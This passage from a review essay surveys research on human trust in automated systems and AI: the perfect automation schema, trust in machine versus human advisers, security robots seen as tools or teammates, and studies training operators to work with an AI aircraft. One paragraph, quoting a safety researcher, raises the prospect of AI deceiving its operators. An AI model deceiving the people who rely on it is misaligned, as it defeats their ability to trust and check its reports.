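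Lyons and Guznov later ran three studies that seem to show the opposite. Two used a human-robot interaction simulator, and the third surveyed F-16 pilots about the automatic system that stops their aircraft from hitting the ground. In all three, people with high expectations trusted the machine more, while all-or-none thinking was unrelated to trust. Both results could be true, because Lyons and Guznov measured how much people trusted a machine, while Merritt and colleagues measured how far trust fell after an error. Operators A and B, for example, have similar trust until something goes wrong. However, *Trust in the Danger Zone* (2022) did link all-or-none thinking to lower trust in a security robot.

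The questionnaire has problems. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, gave it to 475 people online while developing a different questionnaire. They checked its reliability, meaning how consistently the statements in each part measure the same thing. Perfect reliability is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. High expectations scored 0.69 and all-or-none thinking 0.64, which they judged inadequate. The two parts correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.05 and 0.38 in the two samples from 2015, so it is unclear whether the questionnaire measures one belief or two.

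Low reliability makes correlations look weaker than they are. With a reliability of 0.64, a true correlation of 0.50 between all-or-none thinking and some perfectly measured outcome would appear as about 0.40. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues wrote an updated scale with acceptable reliability, but it was only about as good as the old one at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use. So low reliability was probably not the main limit on what the old scale could predict.

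The 2019 averages also count against the idea that most people hold the schema. Respondents averaged 2.65 for high expectations and 2.70 for all-or-none thinking, both below the neutral midpoint of 3. If the scores were roughly bell-curved, only about a third of respondents leaned towards each belief. The same people averaged 3.92 on a measure of their general tendency to trust machines, so most of them trusted machines without thinking them perfect.

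Even so, *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024), a review, says that people commonly assume machines are perfect until they have seen or heard otherwise. A person may act on this assumption and still disagree with a statement containing the word "always". But the questionnaire gives little support for the claim that people in general hold this schema.

### Trust in machines compared with trust in people

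In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) tried to extend the schema to AI and found nearly the opposite. Their three online experiments had final samples of 281, 268 and 274 people. Participants assessed loan applications, estimated how much of a simulated X-ray looked suspicious, or judged how reactive the contents of containers at a chemical plant were.

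Before each decision, participants saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI, a conventional decision support system with a fixed algorithm, or an experienced colleague, depending on their group. The researchers told everyone the source was more than 90% reliable. For half the participants, all ten recommendations were correct. For the other half, the seventh was obviously wrong, such as a full loan for someone with no job and a lot of debt. Afterwards, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100.

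| Task | Experienced colleague | AI | Conventional decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 85 | 76 | 78 |
| X-rays | 83 | 66 | 70 |
| Chemical plant | 79 | 67 | 67 |

People trusted the human most in every task, and after an error they were at least as forgiving of the machines as of the human. They also underestimated how reliable the advice was. Even people who saw ten correct loan recommendations out of ten estimated the source's reliability at 86% on average, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that machines are perfect.

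Rieger and colleagues call this pattern the imperfect automation schema. In their definition, trust in AI stays lower than trust in a human expert, and trust in both falls after a failure and slowly recovers as correct recommendations follow.

The experiments lasted only about ten minutes each, and participants had little at stake. The researchers also excluded 77 people who had copied the obviously wrong recommendation exactly, because they couldn't tell whether these people had been inattentive or had trusted the advice too much. Excluding them was reasonable, but it may have removed some of the people with the strongest faith in machines.

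Whether researchers find a preference for machines or for people can also depend on which person they choose for the comparison. The human helpers in earlier studies were not presented as experts, whereas the colleague in these experiments was. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, tested the effect of expertise with another simulated X-ray task and found that people trusted a human expert more than an AI, and an AI more than a human novice.

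Forgiveness again did not differ between the AI, the expert and the novice, even though this experiment measured behaviour as well as attitudes. The disagreement with Prahl and Van Swol, who found a large difference, therefore remains unexplained. The studies used different tasks and gave participants different choices, but nobody has shown which of these differences matters.

People's preferences also depend on their role. In the loan experiment, Rieger and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to let the same kind of source, AI or human, judge their own case alone. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness was 3.7 for the AI and 2.8 for the human. The researchers suggest that people value broad expertise in a colleague, but want consistency and a lack of personal bias when they are being judged.

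### Experienced aircrew and student pilots

In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) compared 37 French student pilots, aged 20 to 28, with 37 fighter pilots and navigators, aged 29 to 46. Both groups had military training, and the older group had flown real close air support missions. In these missions, aircraft attack ground targets near friendly troops, so a mistake can kill those troops.

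In each of 64 trials, participants saw two conflicting satellite images of a possible target and had five seconds to choose one. One image came from a human controller on the ground and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. Labels gave each source's reliability as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The researchers designed each pair so that neither image was more likely to be chosen on looks alone. They expected the older, more experienced group to favour the AI when the two sources were equally reliable.

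| Share of choices that went to the human controller | Students | Experienced aircrew |
|---|---|---|
| Human labelled more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Both labelled equally reliable | 60% | 71% |
| AI labelled more reliable | 37% | 28% |

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the experienced aircrew clearly preferred the human when the reliability labels were equal. The students leaned the same way, but their preference fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.07). The difference between the two groups also fell just short when the labels were equal (p = 0.08). It was significant only when the human was more reliable (p = 0.03).

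When the AI was more reliable, experienced aircrew chose it slightly more often than students did, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Their apparently stronger preference for the human may therefore partly reflect a stronger tendency to follow the reliability label. That tendency can't fully explain the preference, because equal labels gave them no reason to choose either source.

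The preference may also have come mostly from the experienced aircrew's specific knowledge of human controllers, which the students lacked, rather than from beliefs about machines. The aircrew knew the kind of mission on which controllers guide aircraft, whereas the AI drone was hypothetical. The two groups also differed in age, so the study cannot separate the effect of age from that of experience.

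People in other settings have instead preferred automation. In an experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), participants who knew that an algorithm and a person were equally accurate delegated the decision to the algorithm 66% of the time. Marchand and colleagues suggest that the high stakes of close air support may have made their participants warier of automation.

Some evidence supports this. In *Differences in trust between human and automated decision aids*, Pearson and colleagues (2016) asked 126 people to choose the safest route for a military convoy when a person and an automated tool gave conflicting advice. Trust in the human rose with the perceived risk. But Marchand and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes, in which 40 people from an air base chose the automated tool more often as the risk rose. Risk probably affects which source people rely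 on, but not in the same direction for everyone.

### From belief to use

Operators' general beliefs about machines matter for safety mainly if they change what operators do. There is some evidence that these beliefs affect what people say they would do. In a 2019 study, Merritt and colleagues asked people how closely they would monitor automation in five imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car, when they had a lot else to do. People with higher expectations of automation tended to say they would monitor it less (a correlation of −0.25), while all-or-none thinking made no clear difference. People might act differently in a real car, because they cannot always predict their own behaviour.

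Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, recorded how 17 Army aviators actually used automation at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The aviators averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four trials of about five minutes, they managed four tasks at once on a computer: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to the automation whenever they liked, or when a drop in their performance triggered a prompt. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

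Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they rated their trust in the system they had just used. Aviators who trusted automation more in general also trusted this system more, though the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). But neither kind of trust predicted how much of the time they used the automation, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they accepted its prompts.

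The task mattered much more to whether aviators used the automation. Across the 68 trials, they chose to hand over resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a heavier workload. Whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable made no significant difference to how much they used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough.

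With only 17 people, a correlation between general trust and use would need to be nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also measured a general tendency to trust, not the perfect automation schema.

Still, the result fits other evidence that how much people trust a source can differ from how much they use it. In the loan experiment by Rieger and colleagues, people trusted the human more but followed all three sources about equally closely, a mismatch like the one in Xie's drone game. A busy operator may give a task to a machine because nobody has time to do it manually. General beliefs might have more influence when the operator has time to choose, such as when deciding whether to look again at a valley that a drone has reported empty.

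### What would reconcile the findings

Some of the disagreement may arise because studies measure trust at different times. Marchand and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Merritt, Sinha and others in which people first favoured an automated adviser over a human one, then moved towards the human as they gained experience with both. A study that records only first choices could find a preference for machines, while one that records trust after many trials could find the reverse.

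General beliefs may also have changed over the years. Dzindolet's students had grown up with much simpler automation, while Rieger and colleagues ran their three experiments in late 2020 and early 2021. Marchand and colleagues think that more contact with automation and its limits may have weakened people's bias in its favour. But the newer studies also changed the tasks and the description of the human, so comparing them with the older ones cannot isolate the effect of time. Repeating the 2002 experiments with the original materials would be a more direct test.

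Studies of forgiveness also tend to compare averages, which could hide a sharp loss of trust if only a minority of people think in all-or-none terms. Merritt and colleagues measured this belief in individuals but studied only automated aids. Rieger and colleagues compared machines with people but measured participants' general trust in technology rather than the schema.

Combining the two designs would give a better test. Participants would answer the updated questionnaire, then work with a machine, a human expert or a human novice, all with the same record and the same single error. The researchers would measure trust and use before and after the error. If the perfect automation schema is right, people who score high on all-or-none thinking should stop using the machine after its error but forgive the same error in a person. If they respond the same way to both, the questionnaire is measuring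 a general intolerance of mistakes rather than a belief specific to automation.

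## A security robot seen as a tool or as a teammate

The perfect automation schema is a belief about machines that do a job for their users, but some newer machines do work more like a colleague's. A security robot might report that a man at a checkpoint looks afraid, give the evidence for that judgment and recommend stopping him. An operator could treat the report like a reading from a metal detector or like a remark from a fellow guard.

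Matthews and colleagues trace these two reactions to the tool and teammate models. In both models, trust depends on how well the robot does its job, but in the teammate model it also depends on whether the robot seems sincere and supportive.

Whether a person sees a machine as a tool or a teammate depends on both the person's disposition and the machine's design. People are more likely to see it as a teammate if they hear it reason aloud, and as a tool if it displays numbers. But some people see human qualities in almost anything, while a software developer may keep treating a chatbot as a tool even during a very personal conversation. The model can also change. A decision aid may start to seem like a teammate once it refers to earlier work with the operator, and poor social skills may undo that impression.

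### Measuring the two models

In *Individual Differences in Trust in Autonomous Robots* (2020), Matthews, Lin and colleagues used the Robot Threat Assessment scale (RoTA), a questionnaire with 20 short scenarios in which an operator and a robot investigate a possible threat. In ten, the robot takes physical measurements, such as testing for traces of explosives or using a thermal camera to find people inside a building. In the other ten, it makes judgments about people, such as whether a face looks aggressive or a voice sounds anxious. After each scenario, respondents rate how far the robot is making a psychological judgment, how confident they are that it is right, and how likely they would be to act on its recommendation.

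The researchers then used factor analysis, which identifies groups of answers that rise and fall together. They found two factors, trust in physical measurements and trust in psychological judgments, and linked the first to the tool model and the second to the teammate model. The factors overlap a lot. When 118 students later filled in the scale, their confidence in the two kinds of robot correlated at 0.69, so each accounted for about half the variation in the other.

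The perfect automation schema was related to both kinds of trust. Dislike of robots was related only to lower trust in psychological judgments. The researchers measured dislike with Nomura and colleagues' *Negative Attitude toward Robots Scale* (2006), which has 14 statements about interacting with robots, their influence on society and emotional contact with them. One is "I would feel nervous operating a robot in front of other people."

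Two kinds of trust do not prove that there are two mental models. Someone may doubt that a camera can detect fear because they think the technology is poor, and still see the robot as a tool. The questionnaire also has weaknesses. An expert review, the HRI Scale Database's *Robot Threat Assessment (RoTA) Scale* page, scores it 38% because it met five of 13 guidelines. The database scores the negative attitudes scale 69%. The reviewers marked RoTA down partly because the paper does not print the scenarios in full, and because the researchers tested the two factors on the same people whose answers had produced them. The researchers also had no second sample for checking the scale against other measures.

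### A robot on a convoy route

A second sample, in Lin and colleagues' *Trust in the Danger Zone*, consisted of 118 psychology students at a university in the south-eastern United States. Each played a soldier travelling ahead of a motorcade through a simulated town, with a robot partner that they never saw. At each of 24 scenes, they stopped and looked around for about 20 seconds, then read a message from the robot saying whether the area was safe or threatening and why.

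The researchers assigned half the students to a robot that cited physical evidence, such as heat from a fire or the outline of a weapon on an X-ray. The other half had a robot that cited psychological evidence, such as agitated speech or a facial temperature that suggested stress. The scenes and the robot's verdicts were the same for both groups.

The scenes also varied in how dangerous they looked. Quiet ones had new buildings and one suspicious object, while the most dangerous had boarded-up windows, fire or smoke, and people who seemed ready to riot. The robot called seven of the eight quiet scenes safe and seven of the eight most dangerous ones threatening. It called half of the eight scenes in between safe and half threatening. After each message, students rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the robot's assessment and how likely they were to act on its recommendation. Nobody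 told them whether the robot had been right.

The students' trust depended most on whether the robot's verdict matched what they could see of the scene. Trust averaged about 4 when the two matched and about 2.5 when they did not. The type of evidence made no significant difference to average trust. This was surprising because people who read the RoTA scenarios had trusted physical measurements more.

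The groups differed more in which students trusted the robot. The table shows how strongly students' attitudes before the task correlated with their average trust during it. In groups of 59, a correlation must be at least about 0.26 in either direction to be statistically significant.

| Attitude before the task | Robot citing physical evidence | Robot citing psychological evidence |
|---|---|---|
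| Confidence in robots' psychological judgments (RoTA) | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Confidence in robots' physical measurements (RoTA) | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Willingness to rely on a robot partner | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Dislike of interacting with robots | −0.21 | −0.38 |
| All-or-none thinking about automation | −0.41 | −0.14 |

The first row fits the theory, because confidence in robots that judge people predicted trust only when the robot judged people. The second row does not, because confidence in physical measurements predicted trust only in the robot that judged people, when it should have predicted trust in the robot that took the measurements. In the last two rows, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. When the researchers analysed several attitudes together, dislike of interacting with robots and all-or-none thinking predicted lower trust whichever evidence the robot cited.

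A simpler explanation is that general attitudes to robots matter more when a robot does something unfamiliar. Students may have had some idea of what an X-ray can show but little idea of how well a machine can detect menace in a voice, so they relied on their general attitudes to robots. That would explain the second row without assuming two separate mental models. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

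The experiment also separated the two models less than its design suggests. Students rated how far the robot was making psychological judgments on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.24 in the psychological group and 2.81 in the physical group, a reliable but modest difference. Many students in the physical group, who were supposed to see the robot as a tool, evidently thought it was making some psychological judgments.

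This rating is the closest the experiment came to measuring a mental model during the task. Students who saw more psychology in the robot trusted it more when it cited psychological evidence (a correlation of 0.50), but there was almost no such link when it cited physical evidence (0.09). The other ratings covered trust, how threatening the scene was and the students' own emotions. Nobody asked the students to predict what the robot would report at the next stop or what kind of scene would fool it, so the study shows little about how they thought the robot worked.

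Anxiety and perceived threat did not explain the results either. In the psychological group, students who disliked the idea of robots having social influence felt more anxious during the scenes. But earlier attitudes predicted trust about as well after the researchers controlled for anxiety and for how threatening each student found the scenes.

### How much an alarm is worth

Lin and colleagues describe the students' ratings as broadly consistent with Bayesian reasoning, in which people combine new evidence with how likely they thought something was beforehand. By this reasoning, the surroundings should affect trust.

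Suppose a robot flags 90% of threats and 20% of harmless cases. On a first mission, 100 of 1,000 cases are threats. The robot flags 90 threats and 180 harmless cases, so 33% of its alarms are genuine. On a second mission, 500 of 1,000 cases are threats. The robot flags 450 threats and 100 harmless cases, so 82% of its alarms are genuine.

| | 10% of cases are threats | 50% of cases are threats |
|---|---|---|
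| Genuine alarms per 1,000 cases | 90 | 450 |
| False alarms per 1,000 cases | 180 | 100 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 33% | 82% |
| Chance that a report of "safe" is right | 99% | 89% |

If *b* is the share of cases that are threats, the chance that an alarm is right is

0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*))

An alarm from this robot is more likely right than wrong only if more than about 18% of cases are threats. The same robot's alarms deserve much more confidence on the second mission than on the first, and its reports of safety deserve somewhat less. The Patriot crews in Iraq had trained for something like the second mission and were then sent on something like the first.

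Consistent with this arithmetic, the students trusted alarms more in dangerous-looking streets and reports of safety more in quiet ones. But they did not know how many scenes contained threats or how often the robot was wrong, so there is no way to know what the correct ratings would have been. They could also have produced this pattern by following a much cruder rule of trusting the robot when it agreed with them.

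The difference between seeing the robot as a tool and seeing it as a teammate matters most when the robot has detected something the operator cannot see. In the one scene that tested this, seven people stood near a bus stop on a quiet street, and the robot called the scene threatening. Students trusted the robot more when it cited a weapon on an X-ray than when it cited agitated speech that they could not hear. They may have been weighing the quality of the evidence, as a Bayesian would, but one scene is not enough to tell.

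A later task from the same research programme is a better test because it had correct answers. Matthews and colleagues taught participants how strongly various cues predicted that a figure was a threat. Participants then combined cues they could see with cues that a human or AI partner reported. They did this fairly rationally, but gave too little weight to some of the partner's cues. Signs of aggression, for example, counted for less when the partner reported them than when participants saw them themselves.

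The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes a study in which radiologists often overrode an AI tool's confident predictions and often deferred to its uncertain ones when their own judgment was better. On average, access to the tool did not improve their performance. If the tool was more accurate when it was more confident, the radiologists did roughly the reverse of what Bayesian reasoning recommends.

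### Disagreements with a tool and with a teammate

In the 2026 theory, the operator's mental model also affects what happens when person and machine disagree. With the tool model, the disagreement is technical. For example, a person and a program may both check a suspicious email for bad grammar, a missing signature and a forged sender address, but give these signs different weights. Researchers can use the Brunswik lens model to estimate each one's weights from past judgments and compare them with how well each sign predicts fraud. The weights can then be corrected or averaged.

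People who see the robot as a teammate are more likely to reason through stories about characters and motives, as a parole board does when it imagines a prisoner's life after release. Two stories about what a stranger intends may be incompatible, and then they can't be sensibly averaged. The argument can also become personal, because an operator may feel that the robot looks down on their work, has taken a job that should be theirs or is trying to take charge. To settle such a dispute, the operator has to trust that the robot is both competent and well-intentioned.

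Matthews and colleagues describe three ways in which the model can harm the team:

- An operator who pictures a socially capable machine as a tool may not discuss the disagreement with it, and so misjudge what it is trying to do.
- An operator who pictures it as a hostile teammate may talk to it but assume that it wants to dominate.
- An operator who pictures it as an excellent teammate may accept whatever it says and check too little.

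The last of these is complacency, reached by way of liking the machine instead of believing it infallible.

One experiment from the programme suggests that humanlike conversation can make a disagreement worse. Participants again judged urban scenes with a robot partner, but this time the robot disagreed with them in most scenes. Some could question it through scripted dialogue, and some of these also heard it reasoning aloud. Others got only a single explanation or a statement that the robot meant well. Dialogue and audible reasoning each reduced people's trust and willingness to compromise, although the researchers had expected them to increase both.

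Matthews and colleagues suggest that conversation made the robot seem like an obstructive teammate, whereas people who saw it as a tool could blame its errors on the difficulty of the task. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and people may simply have found the robot less convincing as they heard more reasoning they disagreed with. In other studies, where a physical robot cooperated with people, hearing the robot's reasoning had benefits, such as making it seem more intelligent and helping people learn.

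Matthews and colleagues call their theory preliminary and say that designers cannot yet use it to decide how humanlike a given system should be. They regard the tool half as a fairly simple extension of existing work on automation, and the teammate half as newer and more tentative. There is little evidence on how a mental model changes the way people reason or argue with a machine. The influence could also run the other way, since a machine that tells stories may lead people to see it as a teammate. Researchers also have no standard questionnaire that separates trust in a machine's competence from trust in its intentions.

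### Should designers encourage the teammate model?

Many specialists think people should not regard machines as teammates. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the tool metaphor is often better for building products that stay under human control. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team*, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington calls it a mistake to describe AI as a partner, because the word makes people think of it as human. Etzioni says people have to consider a human partner's feelings, but with a machine only the answers matter.

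There is also some evidence that the label "teammate" can put people off. For *What's in a Name?* (2026), Alexandra Harris-Watson and colleagues asked 505 students to imagine an AI joining their team, and called it either a "tool" or a "teammate". Students who read "teammate" thought the AI was more able to think and plan, and students who thought this tended to find it more useful. But once the researchers accounted for these beliefs about the AI's mind, the "teammate" label lowered students' ratings of its usefulness and their intention to work with it. Harris-Watson said in Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* that such terms could backfire if people feel the organisation is devaluing them.

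This evidence is fairly weak because the students only read about an AI and the negative effect was inconsistent across the team's studies. In a survey of 751 employees who used AI at work, those who already thought of it as a teammate tended to see more of a mind in it, and those who did see more of a mind tended to trust it more. Choosing to see a machine as a teammate may be quite different from having a manager introduce it as one.

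Calling a machine a teammate does not make people trust it as much as a human colleague. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (2024), 127 people imagined a new teammate who was either an AI or a human. They considered the AI less trustworthy and felt less personal trust in it.

One objection to the teammate model is that machines lack qualities a teammate needs, such as self-awareness or a good mental model of the people around them. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion among human factors specialists, gives the usual reply that people work in teams with search-and-rescue dogs, which also lack human abilities. The comparison is limited because a machine that talks fluently may lead people to assume it has abilities it lacks.

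A stronger reply is that the tool model can hide dangers. *Do we have to train AI as a creature*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the AI safety researcher known as Davidad as warning that "tools don’t lie to you but creatures do." An operator who thinks of an AI as a measuring instrument may look for faults but never consider that it might deceive them. The essay argues instead that people can learn about AI deception and still regard AI as a tool. That may be right, but they would have to change their model of a tool, because nothing about an ordinary tool suggests that it could deceive them.

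Some people look for a middle way between "tool" and "teammate". *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes the metaphor of a sidekick, and Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest calling today's systems "support". For the operator of a security robot, the word probably matters less than what it leads them to expect. An operator can't learn from either "tool" or "teammate" that the robot wrongly flags one harmless person in five.

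### Training people on their own biases

Lin and colleagues propose tailoring training to each trainee. Someone whose answers show great faith in humanlike robots would learn mainly about the robot's errors and its limits as a computer, while someone with a low opinion of robot teammates would learn mainly about what the robot does well. The robot's explanations could vary between operators in the same way. Organisations might also prefer operators with moderate scores, to avoid those most inclined to trust a robot too much or too little. The 2026 paper likewise suggests personalised training for people disposed to adopt the wrong mental model.

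No published study appears to have tested this proposal. Lin and colleagues did not examine whether the attitudes they measured can change, and they note that the attitudes may matter less as operators get to know a particular robot. The closest study is *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026), which examined whether people can learn the skills of working in a team with an AI. Teaching those general skills is different from showing people their own leanings and correcting for those leanings.

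The questionnaires are not yet good enough to sort individuals by how much they will trust the robot. A correlation of 0.42 means that confidence in robots' psychological judgments accounted for about 18% of the variance in trust among students in the psychological group. Many people with extreme scores would therefore trust the robot about as much as everyone else.

A trainer would also need to know how much trust is right. The convoy experiment could not show this, so a student who trusted the robot less than average may have been either biased or sensibly cautious. The right level of trust also depends on the mission. If one case in ten is a threat, two out of three alarms from the robot in the example are false, and teaching sceptics to believe them could make their decisions worse.

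## Learning how an AI aircraft behaves before a reconnaissance mission

Trainers can teach operators about the particular machine they will use, instead of trying to correct their general attitudes. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared giving people a written description of an AI aircraft with letting them practise with it. Sixty university students and faculty members flew simulated reconnaissance missions alongside the aircraft, then predicted what it would do in particular situations.

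### The mission and the AI aircraft

Each participant flew one aircraft over a map, and the AI flew the other. In each four-minute round, the pair tried to identify whether targets were neutral or hostile, covering as many as possible. Hostile targets had weapons, which the pair also had to identify. An aircraft could identify a target from a safe distance, but to identify a weapon it had to fly within the weapon's range and risk damage. Each aircraft began with ten health points. The AI aircraft was harder to damage, so participants had good reason to let it identify the weapons.

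The AI aircraft followed fixed rules and did not learn. It flew to the nearest target that fitted its current priorities, which covered what to look for (targets only, or weapons too) and where to look (one quarter of the map, or all of it). Participants could switch between three control modes at any time:

- In automatic mode, the aircraft set its own priorities. It decided whether to pursue weapons from its remaining health and the number of hostile targets nearby. It concentrated on one quarter of the map only if that quarter had at least seven more unidentified targets than any other.
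- In priorities mode, the participant chose what the aircraft looked for and where, and the aircraft found its own way.
- In override mode, the participant sent the aircraft to a chosen point or told it to hold its position.

The researchers divided participants into three groups of 20, balanced for age, gender, trust in automation, and experience with AI and video games. The first group read a six-page description of the AI aircraft, modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish with machine-learning models. It covered the aircraft's decision rules, path planning, strengths, weaknesses, and technical details. The second group flew a training round with the AI aircraft, with nothing at stake. The third, a control group, was told only that the aircraft would help with the search and how to give it commands. The first and third groups also flew a training round, but without the AI aircraft.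 Everyone then flew the same four maps with the AI aircraft.

### What each group understood

After the last round, participants took a three-question quiz about what the AI aircraft would do.

| Question | Control group | Readers | Practice group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it go to a single nearby target or a distant cluster? | 45% correct | 60% | 47% |
| On its way to a quarter it has been sent to, will it detour to identify nearby targets? | 75% | 80% | 89% |
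| Will it prioritise a quarter with six more targets than the others? | 30% | 45% | 47% |
| Average score out of 3 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

The reading and practice groups did slightly better than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). The study was too small to show whether the difference was real. By a rough calculation, a study of this size would detect a true difference this large only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take around 80 people in each group.

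The scores are also low. If every question had two possible answers, as the published example does, guessing would give an average of 1.50, the same as the control group's score. The control group had already spent 16 minutes flying with the AI aircraft when it took the quiz. Everyone took the quiz after the mission, so the scores don't show how much the readers and the practice group knew at the start, or how far the control group caught up during the mission.

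In the third question, six extra targets are not enough to make the aircraft prioritise a quarter, because its rule requires seven. Most of the control group got this wrong, perhaps because they assumed an intelligent machine would go where there was most to find. If so, they used a general belief to fill a gap in their mission-specific model. More than half the readers also got it wrong, even though their document described the aircraft's decision rules. In interviews, most participants said the formulas behind the automatic mode were too complex to use during the game.

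The interviews suggest that the groups thought about the aircraft differently. Eight readers repeatedly explained its actions by its internal processes, compared with four people in the other two groups combined. Fifteen people in the practice group, 11 in the control group and eight readers described it mainly by its behaviour. Four people in the control group treated it as a black box.

However, the interviewers' questions may have caused some of these differences. The interviewers referred to the document when they questioned participants who had read it, but asked everyone else what they had learned by watching the aircraft. That reminder may have led the readers to talk more about the aircraft's internal workings.

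### What each group did with the aircraft

All three groups used priorities mode more than 70% of the time. Of the three groups, readers used override mode the most and automatic mode the least. The practice group used automatic mode the most, especially in the first two rounds.

This difference makes sense because the practice group had tried automatic mode when mistakes had no consequences. Eight people in that group said it worked well, compared with two in the other groups. Six people in the other groups were reluctant to use it because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment during the mission. Some of these six were readers, so a written account of how a mode works may not make people willing to rely on it.

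The practice group used automatic mode less in the later rounds, though the change was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). They may have seen the mode's limits by then, or become better at giving commands. Their quiz answers suggest that they had learned a lot about the aircraft's routes but less about how it chose targets. People can see a route on the screen, but they have to see many choices of target to infer the rule behind them.

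The readers and the practice group told the AI aircraft to identify weapons more often than the control group did. The readers adopted this strategy fastest, and many left the weapons entirely to the AI. The control group also moved towards the strategy in later rounds. The readers had an advantage because their document covered the aircraft's strengths and weaknesses, whereas the others had to notice its resistance to damage during play. Nine readers said that knowing the aircraft's strengths and weaknesses was valuable, compared with four people in the other groups, but eight readers said they needed one or two rounds before they could use the document.

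### Why readers stuck to a safe strategy

The scoring system helps explain why the readers' strategy was good but limited. The team earned 10 points for each target and 5 for each weapon it identified. It also earned 70 points for each health point left on the participant's aircraft and, if it identified everything before time ran out, 15 for each second left. It lost 400 points if the participant's aircraft was destroyed and 300 if the AI's was.

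A participant who identified every target and avoided all damage earned 600 points for the targets and 700 for health, or 1,300 in total. To earn the time bonus as well, the team had to identify every weapon, which the AI aircraft could not do alone in four minutes, so the participant had to take on some of the risk. Losing one health point cancelled the bonus for finishing just under five seconds early. The fastest team finished 84 seconds early and earned a 1,260-point bonus, but many people who tried for the bonus lost more through damage than they gained.

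Early on, readers had a strategy that worked well, so they had little reason to try a riskier one. Bowers and colleagues call this over-fixation because it kept many readers from the highest scores.

But it did not lower their average score. Readers averaged 1,287 points per round, compared with 1,295 for the practice group and 1,275 for the control group. The largest gap, 20 points, is worth only two targets. Readers' scores varied less (a standard deviation of 140, compared with 253 in the practice group and 236 in the control group), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Readers had the highest average in the final round.

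Whether the readers were too cautious depends on how serious damage would be in a real mission. In the game, a good time bonus could make up for a badly damaged aircraft. A commander with a crew on board might prefer the readers' steady results, even if they never scored exceptionally well.

The practice group also reported more effort and frustration than the others. Across all participants, frustration tended to be higher among those who took more damage or identified more weapons than the AI did.

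People also differed in how closely they wanted to control the AI aircraft. Some never gave it a command in four rounds, while seven people directed it constantly and neglected their own aircraft. These seven often became overwhelmed, and some failed a round. But across the whole study, the amount of control people used did not significantly affect their scores.

### General beliefs that got in the way

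Among readers and the practice group, people with experience of AI or machine learning did worse on the quiz than people without it, averaging 1.45 compared with 2.11. Bowers and colleagues had expected them to do better, and suggest that the experienced participants applied what they already believed about rule-based systems to an aircraft that did not always fit those beliefs.

If experienced people's general beliefs had misled them, the effect should have been at least as strong in the control group, which had the least information to correct those beliefs. But experienced people in the control group did better, averaging 1.69 compared with 1.14. Their beliefs may have helped when they had no other information, but made them pay less attention to a description or a practice round. This is only a guess, because nobody measured those beliefs.

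Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. The control group's averages imply that only seven of its members had no AI experience, and that those seven gave eight correct answers in total. Three more correct answers would have raised their average from 1.14 to 1.57. The difference in the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The researchers call the overall trend weak and report no significance test for the difference among readers and the practice group.

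Participants without AI experience also had misconceptions, such as assuming that every machine-learning system keeps learning while people use it. Someone who believes this might expect the aircraft to learn their preferences, or might think it had learned to be cautious when its automatic mode was only responding to damage. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) describes a similar mistake among users of AI companions, who think changes in the system's responses mean the system itself has changed.

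In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), pupils who had tried to spot an AI among human players wondered whether the AI got better between games. Some pupils in *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (2023) believed that AI only has knowledge installed in advance and never learns. This aircraft doesn't learn, so that belief happens to be right about it, but the belief is wrong about AI in general and would mislead anyone who moved on to a machine that does learn.

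### Does a better model make a better team?

We cannot answer this question from the aircraft study, because the groups did not differ reliably in either understanding or score. Narayanan and Feigh (2025) tested it more directly in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* by telling some people how their AI advisers made mistakes. Eighty people recruited online had to place food and a generator in a storm-damaged city, with one AI adviser for the food and another for the generator. Each adviser was right half the time. The advisers also combined information about flooding and no-go areas into a summary map for the participant.

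For half the participants, the two advisers processed this information differently and sometimes produced conflicting maps. The researchers explained the inconsistency and its effect on the maps to 20 of these people but not to the other 20. Everyone completed 12 tasks and received feedback after each.

When the advisers conflicted, people who knew about the inconsistency made worse decisions on average than people who did not. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the explanation gave the informed people an "illusion of understanding", while the conflicting maps made the uninformed people wary. The uninformed people looked at more information and took longer over each decision, which fits this account. The informed people reported less effort and mental demand. They also judged the two advisers more evenly, whereas the uninformed people thought the food adviser made mistakes more often.

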